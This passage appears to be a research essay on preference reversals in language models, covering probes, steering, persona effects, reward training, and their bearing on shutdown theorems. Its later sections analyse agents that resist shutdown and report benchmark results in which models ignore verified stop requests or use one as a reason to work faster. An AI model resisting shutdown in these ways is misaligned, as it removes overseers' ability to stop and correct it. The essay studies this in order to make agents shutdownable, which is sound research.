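A signal can predict choices without affecting them, so Gilg and colleagues tested for an effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They added the preference vector to Gemma's activations on the words of one task and subtracted it on the words of the other. At the strongest setting, 6% of the typical size of the activations, the probability of choosing a task was about 99% when they added the vector on its words and about 1% when they subtracted it.

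That is a change of about 9 in log-odds, larger than most of the position effects in earlier sections. The exact figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing the results. Steering only one of the two tasks moved its probability by about 50 percentage points.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. In the earlier report, steering with a probe from layer 31 shifted choices by only about 17 points. The later experiments found strong effects between layers 17 and 26, peaking at layer 23, although probes at later layers predict utilities better.

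In a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved Qwen's choices by only 6 points, compared with 94 for Gemma at the same relative strength. Qwen may be harder to steer because it sends each token through only some of its components. Even so, the result shows that an accurate probe does not establish that a direction controls choices.

Gemma doesn't seem to need the preference vector to make its choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. The network probably carries information about its preferences in several directions, so changing one can override a choice but removing it has little effect.

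In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a related signal in a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked it to choose between 64 activities, covering every pair in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo score, a chess-style rating. They also extracted directions for emotion concepts from stories about characters who felt those emotions. Activation of the "blissful" direction correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" direction at −0.74.

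Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen would then win about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. So the link between internal signals and choices isn't unique to Gemma. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), these signals are mostly local and may follow a character's emotions while Claude writes a story.

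### Harmful tasks under an evil persona

In the starkest test, Gilg and colleagues told the models to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They compared about 500 harmful prompts with harmless rewrites. The table shows, for Gemma, the average score of the harmful prompts minus the average score of the harmless ones. The text-only baseline is a probe trained on the output of a separate model that turns text into numbers.

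| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The preference probe placed harmful prompts well below harmless ones for the assistant and above them for Kross. The baseline's gap shrank but did not reverse, so the prompt text alone does not easily explain the change.

This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers applied the probe at the end of a response they had filled in for the assistant. At the end of the user's message, Gemma's gap narrowed without changing sign. Qwen's gap narrowed at both points but never reversed.

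The probe also responds to truth. For factual claims that Gemma normally judges correctly, it scored true claims 1.9 standard deviations above false ones. Under a persona who lies compulsively, it scored true claims 1.84 standard deviations below false ones. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap in Qwen2.5-14B. A direction they derived from the model's opinions on value statements had a correlation of 0.995 with one that separates true from false statements about the alphabet. The preference vector may therefore measure something broader than liking a task, such as whether the current character would endorse what it reads.

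### Do personas share a signal?

Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for the assistant and six personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They then applied the probe trained on one persona to the activations of another.

The evil persona's utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. If the assistant's probe always tracked the assistant's own preferences, its scores should have a similar correlation with the evil persona's utilities. The correlation was instead 0.243, so the task scores must have shifted towards the evil persona's preferences, even though the probe was not trained on that persona.

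The prediction is still weak. The probe accounts for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, compared with 75% for the assistant's (these figures are squared correlations). The evil persona is one of the hardest to predict. Across all 42 pairs of training and target personas, the average correlation was about 0.44, and the probe always predicted the target's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

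But the probes' predictions still reflected much of the preferences of the persona they were trained on. Among the six non-assistant personas, Gilg and colleagues found that a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on and at 0.43 with those of the persona it was supposed to predict. With the number of tasks held at 2,000, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation for new personas from 0.49 to 0.71.

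Steering transferred across personas more reliably than prediction did. The assistant's preference vector controlled Gemma's choices under every persona, and could make the evil character choose a harmless task over a harmful one.

Results are mixed when training, rather than a prompt, creates the persona. On Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the assistant's utilities did. On a version of Qwen trained to be a sadist, almost nothing transferred. The assistant's probe scored −0.10 at predicting the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored 0.05 at predicting the assistant's. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", while the October 2026 version claims only that some preference information transfers, which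 fits the results better.

### A shared mechanism and a shared ordering

Two personas can use the same mechanism for valuing options and still rank them differently. Leaving out the constant, we can write the score of task x under persona p as

score(x, p) = w · h(x, p)

Here w is the list of weights, h(x, p) is the list of activations that the task produces under that persona, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The same w can serve every persona while h changes. Suppose the scores come out like this:

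| | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Write a birthday message | 3 | −1 |
| Write a threatening letter | −2 | 2 |

The same weights produce all four scores, and each persona chooses the task that scores higher under that persona. But the two personas rank the tasks in opposite order, so they do not share a preference ordering.

Gilg and colleagues found evidence that personas share part of the mechanism, and they looked for an underlying set of shared preferences. If each persona were the assistant in disguise, the errors in a probe's predictions should lean towards the assistant's preferences. After accounting for the training and target personas, the predictions leaned most towards the mathematician's preferences. The assistant came second, about level with Aura and the strategist. They concluded that no clear persona-independent set of preferences was biasing the predictions.

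A separate ordering for each persona fits these results better than the other explanations for reversals. Random error would not consistently reverse a strong preference. A fixed bias acting only on the final answer would not change the probe's scores. If the model had a single ordering with gaps, only the pairs it does not rank should reverse, but the assistant's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones is among its firmest.

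A single complete ordering could still explain the choices of all the personas if it ranked playing the requested character above doing any particular task. Gilg and colleagues argue that the preference vector does not simply measure obedience to the persona prompt, since steering can make the evil character choose tasks it is prompted to despise. This is a good argument about what the vector measures, but the policy might still adopt each character's values because it prefers to follow instructions.

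What a direction represents can also change. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers from false ones. After a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe's scores reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but stayed roughly the same for basic science. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A reversed score may therefore mean that the model values a task differently, or that the direction no longer measures value. The steering results favour the first explanation for Gemma's personas, because adding the vector made a task more attractive to all of them.

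### From personas to order and wording

Telling a model to be a sadist is a much stronger intervention than listing a car before $3,000. A policy could have a different preference ranking for each character and still have a stable ranking within each, which the order of the options only distorts.

One experiment by Gilg and colleagues is more relevant to order effects. They ran Gemma on a pair of tasks in one order, copied the activations at the end of the prompt, and pasted them into a run with the order reversed. Gemma's choice flipped in about 84% of cases. It still flipped in 75% when they also renamed the labels, but in only 31% when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. They tentatively infer that the activations store both a position to pick and the identity of the preferred task. Even a model with a firm preference must locate its preferred task in the list, so a stored position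 is not itself evidence of a bias.

The closest evidence on changes of wording comes from *Same Outcome, Different Readout*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play a maze game in which a wind carried them to a square worth +15 or −15 points. They looked for a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones, and measured how often it scores a random good outcome above a random bad one, where chance is 50%. To see how well a direction transfers to a new condition, they divided its advantage over chance there by its advantage in the original condition.

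In Qwen3-4B, a direction trained on numerical reports of the score was right 67.0% of the time on such reports and 64.8% of the time when a sentence reported the same score, so it kept 87% of its advantage over 50% (14.8 of 17.0 points). Li and colleagues also trained a direction on games in which a message announced the wind's destination in advance. Its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 58.0% in games without the announcement, so it kept only 24% of its advantage, although the model received the same report of the score afterwards.

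The pattern held in the other models. Transfer from numbers to sentences preserved at least 87% of the advantage, while removing the announcement left between 24% and 55%. Transfer from sentences to numbers was less reliable, preserving 37% to 88%. Like the choices that Trhlik and colleagues collected across writing tasks, this signal depended more on the situation than on the wording. But it tracks a game's outcome, not a preference between two options. An expected loss may also reasonably differ in value from an unexpected one.

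In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of smaller models as they made moral, medical and legal decisions. Rewording the scenario or the options changed 28.6% of decisions on average. The internal difference between decisions that flipped and those that did not grew sharply in the middle and final layers. This might suggest that wording affects the answer after the model has valued the options. However, the researchers examined only the point where the model gives its answer, so they could have missed earlier changes elsewhere in the prompt. Some rewordings also seem to alter the facts, such as one that replaced "a post with harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate".

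None of these experiments can show whether a policy's preferences are complete. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on a fitted utility scale, which always ranks or ties every pair of tasks. Their failure to find a shared ordering also does not prove that there is none. A shared ordering could be spread over several directions, or take a form that no linear probe can read. When they removed the preference vector and trained another probe on what remained, the new direction tracked preferences under other personas almost as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the original.

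A direct test would use pairs of tasks on which Gemma's choice reverses with the listing order. Experimenters could read each task's score inside the paired prompt, in both orders. If the same task scored higher both times while the answer changed, the model would probably have a ranking that position overrides. If the scores reversed along with the answer, the order would be affecting the values themselves. This is possible because the model processes text from left to right, so the first task can affect how it processes the second.

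## Why training on reward can leave reversals in place

A reward is a single number, so a training process that rewards outcomes ranks or ties every pair of outcomes it covers, and the ranking is transitive. The policy may not learn this ordering, because it responds to the whole input, including how the options are worded and ordered. "The car or $3,000" and "$3,000 or the car" are different inputs, and training pushes the policy to treat them alike only to the extent that choosing the worse outcome lowers the reward. The reward also covers only outcomes met in training. Developers mostly reward language models for good answers to users, so a model may have had no training on whether a car beats $3,000.

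### How slowly reward corrects a bias between close options

Suppose option x earns d more reward than option y, and the policy chooses x with probability p. Its expected reward is the reward of y plus p × d. Gradient training adjusts each quantity in proportion to how fast expected reward rises with it. For the log-odds of x this gives

gradient on the log-odds = p(1 − p)d

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the choice is even, and it approaches zero as the choice becomes certain.

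Take the policy from the earlier example, with a learned value gap of 0.5 in favour of x and a bonus of 2 for whichever option comes first. It chooses x 92% of the time when x is first, which makes the gradient 0.070d, and 18% of the time when x is second, which makes it 0.149d. A larger bonus helps in the first case and hurts in the second. If training covers both orders equally, the sums are

gradient on the bonus = 0.070d − 0.149d = −0.079d

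gradient on the value gap = 0.070d + 0.149d = 0.219d

Training lowers the bonus and widens the value gap, but both changes are proportional to the reward difference d. Training therefore corrects the bias a hundred times more slowly when d is 0.01 than when it is 1, and never corrects it when the rewards are exactly tied. Removing the bonus altogether would raise the share of x, averaged over both orders, from 55% to 62%, which would increase expected reward by only 0.069d.

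The correction also depends on what the policy has already learned:

| Learned value gap | Chance of x when first | Chance of x when second | Gradient on the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 18% | −0.079d |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | −0.232d |
| 5 | 99.9% | 95% | −0.044d |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | −0.002d |

With no value gap, the bonus raises reward in one order as much as it lowers it in the other. With a very large gap, the policy chooses x in both orders, so the bonus barely reduces reward. Most of the correction comes from pairs with gaps between these extremes.

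Unbalanced training data can even strengthen the bias. With a value gap of 0.5 between two options and a bonus of 2 for the one listed first, training on reward increases the bonus if the better option comes first in more than about 68% of the examples.

This calculation treats the bonus as specific to one pair. If many pairs share the same bonus, training on pairs with larger reward differences will reduce it for close pairs too. The algorithm also matters. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to a prompt and measures how far each one's reward lies above or below the group's average. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels d. In the example, the gradient on the bonus becomes about −0.12 for any d above zero.

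The slowdown can return if the rewards for identical answers vary by much more than d, because noise then determines the standard deviation and small differences again have little effect. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that ignores any group whose rewards are nearly equal, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation would amplify noise.

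Reversals cluster among close options, as the portfolio tests showed. Decoys affect people in a similar way. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016) found in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* that the attraction effect, in which a decoy shifts people's choices, disappeared when the options differed greatly in expected value.

However, a bonus of constant size would also reverse only close choices, whatever its origin. A bonus that is larger where less reward was at stake would be better evidence for slow correction. Gemma 4 leans much more strongly when the portfolios are identical, which fits that pattern. But this also fits a habit that applies only to exact ties, and Gemma may never have received rewards for choosing portfolios.

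### When menu effects earn more reward

Some menu effects may persist because they are useful. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes a chooser who wants the most valuable option but can only estimate values with some error. The other options on the menu then provide evidence about which estimate to trust.

Their simplest case has three options, x, y and z, with different values drawn at random from the same distribution. If the chooser knows nothing else, x is better than y with probability 1/2. Now suppose it learns that x is better than z. Of the six equally likely rankings, three remain:

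- x, y, z
- x, z, y
- y, x, z

In two of the three rankings where x beats z, x is also better than y. The chooser should therefore flip a coin between x and y when they are the only options, but always take x after seeing that it beats z. In the second case, it will be right two-thirds of the time.

Howes and colleagues extended this to the gambles in a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell. In one problem, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. Wedell added a decoy to the pair, either a 78% chance of $10, which the first gamble beats, or a 62% chance of $13, which the second beats. In about 20% of cases, people switched to whichever gamble beat the decoy.

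The simulated chooser calculated each gamble's expected value with some noise and also compared the gambles' probabilities and prizes directly. It showed the same reversals whenever the calculation contained noise, and none when the noise was zero. It also earned more than a chooser that relied on the noisy calculation alone.

Natenzon (2016), in *Preference reversal or limited sampling?*, points out that random error alone can't produce such reversals, but Howes and colleagues' chooser also uses the rest of the menu to correct for its errors. Its goal never changes, and expected value ranks all the gambles. The chooser learns something about its own estimates from the third option, much as the diner in the restaurant example learned something about the kitchen from seeing frog's legs on the menu.

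The argument depends on where the third option comes from. If an experimenter or a seller deliberately makes z slightly worse than x, x beating z is no evidence of how x compares with y. A policy that learned to use such comparisons on ordinary menus would then make a mistake that a seller could exploit.

If this mechanism explains decoy effects in language models, the effects should shrink as the models get better at calculating value. The hiring experiment does not clearly support this, since the average effect was larger in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. A better test would give one model the same decoys with and without a reliable calculation of each option's value.

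*Learning What to Want* suggests another test: showing the original pair again after the decoy has reversed the choice. The new choice should persist if the larger menu revealed something about stable values, whereas the old choice should return if the values depend on the menu. With a language model, all three questions would have to be in one conversation, because a fresh conversation wouldn't include the information from the decoy. Even then, the model might repeat its last answer only for the sake of consistency.

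### Trained agents that are not language models

There is little evidence from other kinds of trained networks. In the clearest example, *Apparently Irrational Choice as Optimal Sequential Decision Making*, Chen, Chang and Howes (2021) used deep reinforcement learning to train agents to choose among three gambles. Before choosing, an agent could calculate a gamble's expected value or compare two gambles' probabilities or prizes. Each calculation or comparison carried a small penalty and gave a noisy result. The agent received a reward of 1 for choosing the gamble with the highest expected value and −1 for any other choice.

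After three million training samples, the agents showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. Effect sizes ranged from 0 to over 0.43 depending on the noise and costs, compared with averages of 0.17 and 0.14 in two studies of people. The attraction effect grew when calculations were noisier and shrank when comparisons were noisier or the steps cost more. It disappeared when both main gambles had the same advantages over the decoy.

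Agents that could both calculate and compare also earned more than agents that could do only one. Chen, Chang and Howes (2020) reported the same pattern in *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the study that used rewards of 10 and −10.

The menu effects came from the agent's use of comparisons, not from training being slow to correct choices between nearly equal gambles. The reward depended only on whether the choice was right, so an agent lost as much by choosing a gamble worth one cent less than the best as by choosing one worth $10 less.

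But Chen and colleagues built the noise into the task and adjusted both it and the costs until the agents' choices resembled people's. They describe this as a way to show that the agents can produce such effects. The study is good evidence that training on reward can create menu effects, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Every menu had three gambles, so there was no two-option baseline for testing regularity, and the experiments didn't test listing order.

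### Rewarding the same verdict in both orders

Developers can train against order effects directly. Most of this work concerns judge models, which pick the better of two answers. The simplest method is to randomize the order during training, so that position doesn't predict which answer is better. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a judge trained this way was stable when the order changed. The score of another judge, RRM-7B, changed by 46.2 points on one benchmark. The two judges differ in other ways, so randomization may not account for the whole difference.

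Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, went further. They trained a judge on both orders of each pair together and gave it a reward of 1 only if it was right both times. If p₁ and p₂ are its chances of being right in the two orders, its expected reward is p₁ × p₂, and

gradient on the bonus = p₁p₂(p₂ − p₁)

In the worked example, the gradient on the bonus is −0.125, compared with −0.079 when the judge gets a separate reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The new reward also pushes the bonus down when the judge has not yet learned which answer is better. With a value gap of zero, the gradient is −0.080, compared with 0 under separate rewards.

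On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the trained judges were right in both orders more often than the models they started from. The table also includes EvalPlanner, which learned from the same pairs by a different method.

| Model size | Original Llama model | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32.3% | 30.2% | 42.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 48.6% | 56.6% | 60.0% |

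A judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, and one that always answered "A" would score zero. The scores combine accuracy with consistency, so part of the improvement may come from better judgment. The training pairs were also fairly clear-cut. In the mathematics problems, for example, one answer was correct and the other wrong. High scores on such pairs would not show how the judge chooses between equally good answers.

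Zheng and colleagues identify a gap in ordinary GRPO that they call permutation-blindness. Suppose a judge answers "A" in all eight samples for each order, so that every answer is right in one order and wrong in the other. GRPO compares rewards only within the same prompt, so each answer's reward equals its group's average and the judge learns nothing from either order. Zheng and colleagues instead pool the samples from both orders, so the wrong answers score below the average. They also add a consistency reward of 1 if paired samples from the two orders choose the same content and −1 otherwise.

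In tests on three models and seven benchmarks, the method reportedly reduced position and label bias substantially while maintaining overall performance. The consistency reward doesn't require a correct answer, so developers could use it for questions of preference too.

### Two risk attitudes in one model

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt two attitudes to risk. One target was almost risk-neutral, with a risk aversion β of 0.0001, and the other was more cautious, with a β of 0.0045. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log-odds the target implied and trained the model to reproduce them.

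The two targets can rank the same portfolios in opposite orders. Suppose the model chooses between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 15% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. At the scales the trained models reached, the risk-neutral target implies a 98% chance of choosing the riskier portfolio, while the cautious target implies about a 14% chance.

On portfolio pairs outside the training set, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three reported standard errors from its target. The differences are still too small to matter for most choices.

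This method doesn't use reward, so it treats position bias differently. If the training data contain both orders and the target has no position bonus, the sum of the squared errors for the two orders has a gradient of 4b with respect to a bonus b. Training therefore reduces the bonus equally fast for close and distant portfolios.

Buchanan and Foster's original version did not have this advantage, because it kept the model's position bias as part of the target. Their later version removed that bias from the target and added penalties for inconsistency, including favouring a letter when the portfolios are identical, changing a preference when the portfolios swap places, and changing the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added. The last column converts the added-option score into a shift in relative value, as in the earlier comparison of models.

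| Training | Identical options | Transitivity | Added option | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 4.2 |
| β = 0.0001, original | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 | 2.1 |
| β = 0.0001, with penalties | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.1 |
| β = 0.0045, original | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 | 1.3 |
| β = 0.0045, with penalties | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 | 0.6 |

Measured in points of return, the original training reduced the menu effect, and the penalties reduced it much further. At the lower target, the penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because the two trained versions also used different scales. The added-option score fell sharply for both targets after the original training, but the untrained model had scored well mainly because its choices were close to random.

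Removing one kind of inconsistency did not remove the others. With the penalties, transitivity fell slightly for the cautious target, and 5 of 120 chains ended in a cycle.

### Revealing an ordering or creating one

Buchanan and Foster trained two incompatible rankings into the same starting model, so at least one of them must have come from the training. Successful training therefore isn't evidence that the model already had the ranking it ends up with.

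A consistency reward can turn a slight lean into a firm preference, even though it doesn't specify which option should win. With a value gap of 0.5 and a bonus of 2, Zheng and colleagues' consistency reward has a gradient of about −0.34 on the bonus and +0.16 on the value gap, so training lowers the bonus and widens the gap. If the gap were −0.5, the reward would push it just as strongly in the other direction. Once the bonus is gone, the policy can still get more reward by choosing the same option more reliably. The gap therefore keeps growing, and a lean of 0.01 that arose by chance could become a near-certain choice.

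We could test whether training reveals an existing ordering or creates one by training several copies of a model with only the consistency reward, each with a different random seed and a different sample of questions. Before training, we would measure each pair's log-odds in both orders and average them. If training reveals an existing ordering, the copies should agree with one another and with the earlier averages, even on close pairs. If it creates one, the copies should agree on clear pairs but often disagree on close ones.

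Agreement between the copies would not be enough. A policy can earn the full consistency reward by always choosing the option with the longer description, or the one that comes first alphabetically. Either rule gives the same answer in both orders and never produces a cycle, but neither depends on the outcomes. The test should therefore include new wordings that change the length and spelling of each description.

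Even with these controls, the reward would push a policy towards a strict preference between two outcomes when it started with none, whether because it was indifferent or because it had a preferential gap. Experimenters would need to run the small-improvement test before the consistency training, because afterwards it would measure the ordering that training had produced.

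## What reversals imply for shutdown theorems that assume complete preferences

Thornley's three shutdown theorems give conditions under which useful agents will tend to interfere with their shutdown button. A theorem does not apply to a policy that violates one of its conditions, so it matters which conditions, if any, the reversals in language models' choices violate.

### The three theorems

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. These actions change only the probability that someone presses the button. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press.

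The Second Theorem implies that a useful agent will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five of them before an early or a late shutdown. There are then 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If discovering two facts before a late shutdown ties with discovering three before an early shutdown, one more fact on either side breaks the tie. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs.

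According to the Third Theorem, a patient agent will sometimes give something up to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an extra step with no discoveries. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid shutting down before the second step.

The theorems use these conditions:

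| Condition | Theorems | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All | The preference between two options is the same in every menu | A menu effect on the preference itself |
| Transitivity | All | "At least as good as" carries along a chain of options | A cycle of preferences |
| Completeness | Second, Third | No preferential gaps | A pair with no ranking |
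| Backward Induction | First | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account | A change of ordering that it fails to predict |
| Better Chances | First | Preferring X to Y means preferring a higher chance of X over Y | A preference that reverses when the outcomes become uncertain |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First | Moving probability between tied outcomes makes no difference | A preference about which tied outcome is likelier |
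| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First | The agent does not care in itself whether it interfered with the button | An aversion to interfering |
| Pareto Indifference | Third | Only the success at each step and the time of shutdown matter | A preference about anything else |

None of these conditions mentions wording or listing order. The agent has preferences over lotteries (probability distributions over possible futures), and a lottery stays the same however someone describes it. The framework therefore assumes that preferences do not depend on the frame.

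### From a reversal to a broken condition

A reversal in a policy's choices does not by itself show that its preferences are incomplete, or that the theorems do not apply to it. *What's hard about the shutdown problem* explains that we infer an agent's preferences from its choices together with a hypothesis about its decision rule, the rule that turns its preferences into choices. A reversal may show only that this hypothesis was wrong.

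Random error is the simplest case. Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action if it prefers another available one, but a policy that samples its answers sometimes does. Such an agent does what the First Theorem predicts "usually" rather than "reliably", and we can estimate how often. Suppose staying on is worth V more to the agent than shutting down, and interfering with the shutdown button lowers the chance of a press by d. For an agent that maximises expected value, interfering is then worth d × V more than leaving the button alone.

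Let V be 10, on a scale where one unit of value adds 1 to the log-odds. If interfering lowers the chance of a press by 50 percentage points, it is worth 5 more than not interfering, and the agent interferes 99.3% of the time. If it lowers the chance by 5 points, it is worth 0.5 more, and the agent interferes 62% of the time. A bonus of 2 for the first option could reverse the choice when the difference is 0.5, but not when it is 5. Noise and fixed biases therefore reduce interference mainly when interfering would have little effect on the chance of a press.

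If the policy has a separate ordering for each context, the First Theorem applies to whichever ordering is active when the agent decides about the button. The agent might try to avoid shutdown while writing code and seek it while writing a vlog script, and we want neither behaviour.

A single preferential gap anywhere violates Completeness, because the condition covers every pair of lotteries. However, a gap between a car and $3,000 would not help an agent avoid the theorem's conclusion about shutdown. Thornley's proof that a lack of preference between two outcomes is fragile uses Completeness only to rule out a gap between those two outcomes. We could restate the theorem for pairs without gaps, and it would still cover every early and late shutdown that the agent ranks or ties. To avoid the conclusion, the agent needs gaps between early and late shutdowns.

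Menu effects break Option Set Independence, and Stuart Armstrong proposed using this deliberately. His agents' utility function includes a correcting term that adjusts to keep them always indifferent to the shutdown button. Thornley thinks the idea shows some promise, but notes that Nate Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be shutdownable. Accidental menu effects, like those that decoys cause, are less promising because nothing makes them cancel the agent's preference about the button.

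### Allowing shutdown under one wording

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, describes an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and will probably shut down early. If it resists, it makes none now but will probably shut down late, after making two.

| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
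|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Suppose an agent that maximises expected paperclips expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists shutdown and 1.2 if it allows it, so it resists. Now suppose the agent also values obeying a polite request as much as one extra paperclip, but places no extra value on obeying a blunt one. If the request is polite, allowing shutdown is worth 2.2 and resisting is still worth 1.8, so the agent complies. If the request is blunt, it resists.

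This agent has a complete ordering under each wording, but no context-free preference between allowing and resisting shutdown. Even under the polite wording, it allows shutdown only while the stakes are low. If a late shutdown would bring N further paperclips instead of two, allowing is worth 2 + 0.1N and resisting is worth 0.9N, so the agent resists a polite request once N is above 2.5.

Thornley proposes a different kind of agent, which has preferences between futures of the same length but a preferential gap between any two futures of different lengths, and calls this POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"). Suppose that if shutdown comes early, allowing it gives one paperclip and resisting it gives none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it gives 1 + N paperclips and resisting it gives N. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows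 it however large N is.

Thornley argues that a competent agent with such gaps will always see some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, whatever it does. It therefore chooses between two lotteries that cover the same possible shutdown times. This is his reply to the objection that such an agent would choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Thornley adds the condition that an agent will not sacrifice anything to shift probability between outcomes it does not rank, which rules out resisting when that requires a sacrifice.

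The argument doesn't cover every case. If the agent resists and survives, it may conclude that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips later. Resisting would then be better if shutdown comes late (10 paperclips against 3) and worse if it comes early, so the rule doesn't determine whether the agent should resist. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because the agent would do better still by spending very few resources on resistance.

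These gaps in preference must meet a much stricter condition than any the choice experiments might reveal. Someone who can't rank pistachio ice cream against mint will still choose pistachio if raisins make the mint worse, but the agent must have no preference between an early and a late shutdown, however much either is improved or worsened.

The agent's preferences also need to stay the same when the menu changes. To extend the argument beyond two options, Thornley assumes that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the options that remain. If adding a third option could reverse the agent's preference for allowing shutdown, the proof would fail. So a menu effect that makes the shutdown theorems inapplicable to a policy can also remove the guarantee that POST is meant to provide.

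### Shutdown requests to current models

Current models comply with some shutdown requests and not others. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted six kinds of shutdown request into recordings of agents and developers at work, mostly on programming tasks, and tested seven models 63,000 times in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator.

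In recordings of real developers' sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, compared with 6.1% of all requests. Kimi K3 failed to comply with 7.4% of requests that cited an emergency in a live system, compared with 1.8% overall. The requests gave different reasons for stopping, so these are not pure framing effects. But Qwen's rate also varied between sets of programming tasks when the six requests stayed the same, from 0.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.

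Part of the variation reflects doubt about who sent the request, and a model that obeys its operator but ignores an impostor isn't reversing a preference. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. In runs without the signature system, Claude Fable 5's rate there rose from zero to 23.0%. It also stopped for only one of 32 fake requests that the researchers hid in files and query results, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26.

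Doubt about the sender cannot explain all of the non-compliance, though, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions came after the system had confirmed the signature. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. When one order to stop mentioned that the token budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi treated the order as a reason to work faster.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, tried to create the preference gaps that Thornley's proposal needs. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that shrinks each time the model chooses another future of the same length. On new tasks, the models chose short and long futures almost equally often, and still picked the better option of each length.

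The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a lower score at every length to make a late shutdown more likely:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying | 62% | 30% |
| Llama: average probability of paying | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen: prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% |
| Llama: prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

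This is encouraging because the training included no choices between lotteries. But accepting a loss to influence shutdown 30% of the time is far from never doing so, and software that samples the model's answers would act on that 30%. Llama also overgeneralized, becoming less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so raised its score at every length.

### Money pumps

A common argument is that reversals will not last, because others can exploit an agent that reverses its choices. On this view, competition and further training would push agents towards a single complete ordering, so the shutdown theorems would apply to future systems even if they do not fit current ones.

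An order effect is enough to build a money pump. The policy from the earlier example values x at 0.5 more than y and adds a bonus of 2 to whichever option comes first. If it owns y and a dealer offers to swap y for x for a fee, listing the swap first, the policy will probably accept any fee below 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The dealer then offers to swap x back for y, again listing the swap first, and the policy will probably accept any fee below 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After both swaps, the policy owns y again and can have paid almost 4, which is twice the bonus.

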